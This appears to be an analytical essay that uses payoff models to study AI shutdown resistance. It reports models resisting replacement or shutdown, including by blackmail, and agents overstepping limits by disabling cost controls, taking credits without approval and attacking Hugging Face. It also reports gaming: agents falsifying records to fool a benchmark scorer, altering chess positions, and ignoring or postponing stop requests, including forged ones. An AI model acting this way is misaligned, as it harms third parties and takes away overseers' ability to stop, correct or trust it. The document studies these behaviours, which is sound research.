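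A 2025 Anthropic study seems to provide better evidence of self-preservation. According to a reader of *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* who quotes it, most models attempted blackmail in a fictional company even when they had no explicit goal and the only threat was replacement by a system with the same aims. T is close to zero in that case, so the result looks like evidence for S.

Some of the models' reasoning suggests a different explanation, that they were trying to help but were overconfident. They argued that they had served the company well, so replacing them must be a mistake, or that nobody could verify the new system's aims. Anthropic suspected a combination of self-preservation, faulty reasoning and distrust of the setup. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic tested 16 models and had not seen such behaviour in actual deployments.

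Fortune also quotes a study in which models disabled shutdown mechanisms to protect other AI systems. Assuming a purely selfish survival drive would not have predicted this behaviour. The S in the payoff model may have to include the survival of others, or the models may have been reproducing a familiar kind of story.

### Stop requests in ordinary work

Most of these tests use one artificial scenario, which a model may recognise. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, instead started from records of agents at work. They cut each record off at ten different points, inserted a stop request at each, and had a model respond. The records came from 50 software-repair tasks, 50 command-line tasks, and 50 real sessions in which developers worked with a coding assistant. With seven models and six different requests, this made 63,000 tests.

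The agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check that the request carried the operator's digital signature. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of the repair tests, 3.6% of the command-line tests and 1.4% of the developer sessions. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on the command line. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

The six requests give different reasons for stopping, which helps to distinguish a motive to finish the task from a motive of self-preservation. One is a notice that the team has cancelled the task and will not use the agent's changes. This removes most of the value of finishing, and it had the lowest failure rate in all three sets of records. In the developer sessions, the rate was 0.3% for a cancelled task and 2.7% for a plain order to stop. Neither request mentions shutting down the agent, so a fear of shutdown would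 not explain the difference.

The agent received a warning that it had used 95% of its token budget, the amount of text it may process, along with an order to terminate at once. This sometimes had the opposite effect. One model, Kimi K3, responded that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out, treating the order as information about how long it had left to work.

In 61% of the failures in developer sessions, or about 0.9% of all the tests on those sessions, the model continued even after a check had confirmed that the shutdown request was genuine. In one case, Kimi postponed a verified shutdown because its finished work had not yet been submitted. The order did not allow a delay, although a helper might sensibly want to save the work. In 18.5% of the failures in developer sessions that Biyani and colleagues could classify by stated reason, the agent agreed to stop and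 then selected "postpone", so not every failure was resistance.

### An order from an unknown sender

The off-switch game assumes that the robot knows who is pressing the switch. A language-model agent receives its operator's orders as text, alongside web pages and files that may contain text from anyone. An outsider can halt the agent if it obeys every instruction to stop, but if it ignores instructions of doubtful origin, it may ignore one from its operator.

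Suppose a proportion r of the stop requests an agent receives are genuine. Ignoring a genuine request causes a loss of a, and obeying a forged one causes a loss of b. The agent should stop if r × a is greater than (1 − r) × b, which means r is greater than b/(a + b). If the losses are equal, it should stop when a request is more likely genuine than not. If a is nine times b, it should stop when the chance that the request is genuine is above 10%.

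Biyani and colleagues also ran their tests without signatures, and planted forged requests in files and query results that the agents would read. The table covers the command-line tasks:

| Model | Ignored a genuine request, signature check available | Ignored a genuine request, no signature check | Obeyed a forged request, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
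| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |

When the models had no way to verify requests, those that most often ignored the operator were also hard to stop with a forged request, while Gemini obeyed nearly everyone. Fable 5's results are close to what the helper model predicts, since it ignored almost a quarter of the requests it could not verify and none of those it could. An observer who saw only the unverified runs might have mistaken its caution for rebellion.

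The signature check may not account for the whole improvement. The version with signatures also identified the trusted operator and reminded agents with each request that they could check it. These instructions may have increased compliance or made it more obvious that the exchange was a test. Two other language models, acting as judges, estimated the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. Their estimates averaged more than 90% for the tests based on repair and command-line tasks and 79% for the developer sessions, about the same as the 81% for transcripts from real use.

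Biyani and colleagues also point out that an agent that persuaded its operator never to send a stop request would score as fully compliant. Their tests do not cover goals that a model might have acquired in training, since all the agents' goals came from the tasks.

### When the permitted route is closed

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) studied a wider range of shortcuts that would help an agent finish its work. In one task, an agent had to preserve a model's training run before a cost-control system ended it. The agent could save a copy and request an extension through official tools, or disable the control. In a second task, it could cover a budget shortfall by taking another team's credits without approval.

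Ten models took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of the cases. They took shortcuts in 17% of their runs, compared with about 2% for the other eight models. These figures include runs in which the instructions permitted the shortcut.

Blocking the official route, so that only a forbidden shortcut could complete the task, had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline. In the payoff model, the shortcut adds nothing to T when the official route also works, so an agent that gives any weight to the rules should take the official route. When that route is closed, the shortcut adds the full value of the task.

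Telling agents that success was critical did not have a comparable effect. A payoff model can account for this. The official route was still open in those runs, so a larger T gave the agent little extra reason to break a rule. The experiment did not combine critical stakes with a blocked route, the case in which the model predicts stakes would matter most.

The same condition was present in the chess tests, where some models altered the position when they could not expect to win by legal moves. This pattern gives engineers a more useful prediction than "capable agents seek power", because they can look before deployment for tasks that the agent cannot complete with the moves it is allowed.

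### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI created this situation by accident in July 2026. It ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a piece of test software through a specified flaw and retrieve some data as proof. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw did not allow a break-in. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) describes what the agents did.

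OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them, many with impossible tasks, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to some of its systems.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Stealing correct answers mattered less, because they had worked out within hours how to produce the data that would serve as proof. But they believed, from a published description of the benchmark, that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the data. So they looked for ways to make a false solution appear genuine, and hoped that Hugging Face held records that would help.

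As far as METR could establish, OpenAI's version of the benchmark did not include that check and the agents could have passed with the data they already had, so much of their effort went into defeating a safeguard that did not exist. The assistant in the game with three operating systems made the same kind of error when it chose badly because it was wrong about what the human could see. A modeller who knew the agents' goal and the true rules would have predicted a quick, simple fraud and missed the attack on another company.

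### Players and moves that the benchmark left out

The benchmark's design suggests modelling it as a game between one agent and a piece of software, with a scorer that reports the result. An agent given an impossible task has no winning strategy in that game. A modeller who assumed the agents were isolated would not have listed the moves that mattered, such as recruiting other agents or attacking an outside company.

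The human side also had more than one player. OpenAI ran the evaluation, the benchmark's developers had written the tasks, and Hugging Face had no part in the test until the agents attacked it. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. In the cases METR examined, when agents planned to falsify their records, their stated reason was always to deceive the automatic scorer, never to deceive people. Most of the harm fell on people who hardly figured in the agents' plans. The conflict models therefore describe this incident poorly.

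The agents coordinated well enough to lend some support to Salib and Goldstein's treatment of AI as a single player, but not well enough to make it accurate. One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. METR thinks the group achieved things its members could not have achieved alone, but the members also duplicated work and sometimes came into conflict.

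The agents' willingness to take risks for one another is the hardest part of their behavior to represent as a payoff. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would give the others information about the scorer. Several crashed or ended their own runs this way. Others recruited volunteers among agents that were running out of budget or believed they had already been disqualified. An agent that cared only about its own score would have risked nothing by helping at that point, but it would have had no reason to help. METR attributes the help partly to a general inclination to assist peers.

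This behaviour is also evidence against a strong survival drive, since agents with such a drive would not have volunteered to crash. It is compatible with Omohundro's argument, in which survival matters only as a means to an agent's goals. An agent that aims for the group to defeat the scorer can further that goal by ending its own run.

Hundreds of the agents pursued the same unintended aim for days, whereas Hägele and colleagues' comparison with industrial accidents might lead one to expect scattered, unrelated failures. But the agents could read one another's messages, so their consistency may be due as much to persuasion as to a goal they shared from the start.

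### How far one investigation can go

Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon joined the attack. METR studied only agents that had used the board, so this figure is not a base rate for AI agents, or even for agents on this benchmark. The thousands of agents that never found the board may have behaved differently, and the task itself called for breaking into software. At least one agent that learned of the attack judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, according to an excerpt quoted in a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

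METR inferred the agents' motives from their chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. This text can be misleading. In the tests with sums, some models reported that they had followed instructions when they had done the opposite. The agents in July had one less reason to disguise their reasoning, because they appeared to think that the scorer would not read it. They tried to falsify records of their actions but showed no interest in altering their chains of thought. That makes the text more credible as a record of what they planned, although it still may not reveal what caused an agent to adopt its plan.

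The investigators also spent only six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI set the period under investigation and agreed seven questions with the investigators, including one that OpenAI had added. It could also remove confidential information, though METR reports that every important redaction was mentioned. One reader criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation when the terms were so restrictive.

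OpenAI has separately stated that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, which suggests that the behaviour did not begin with this benchmark. METR had no mandate to examine that period or to determine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot. That judgement is about how serious such an incident can be, and accepting it does not require knowing how often agents will behave this way.

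A fuller inquiry would have to look at training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions METR thinks investigators should ask, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse under other circumstances. Assigning the agents a payoff is supposed to let us answer the second question. Investigators could run the same models in altered versions of the July evaluation, for instance with solvable tasks or scoring rules the agents know, and see whether they still attack.
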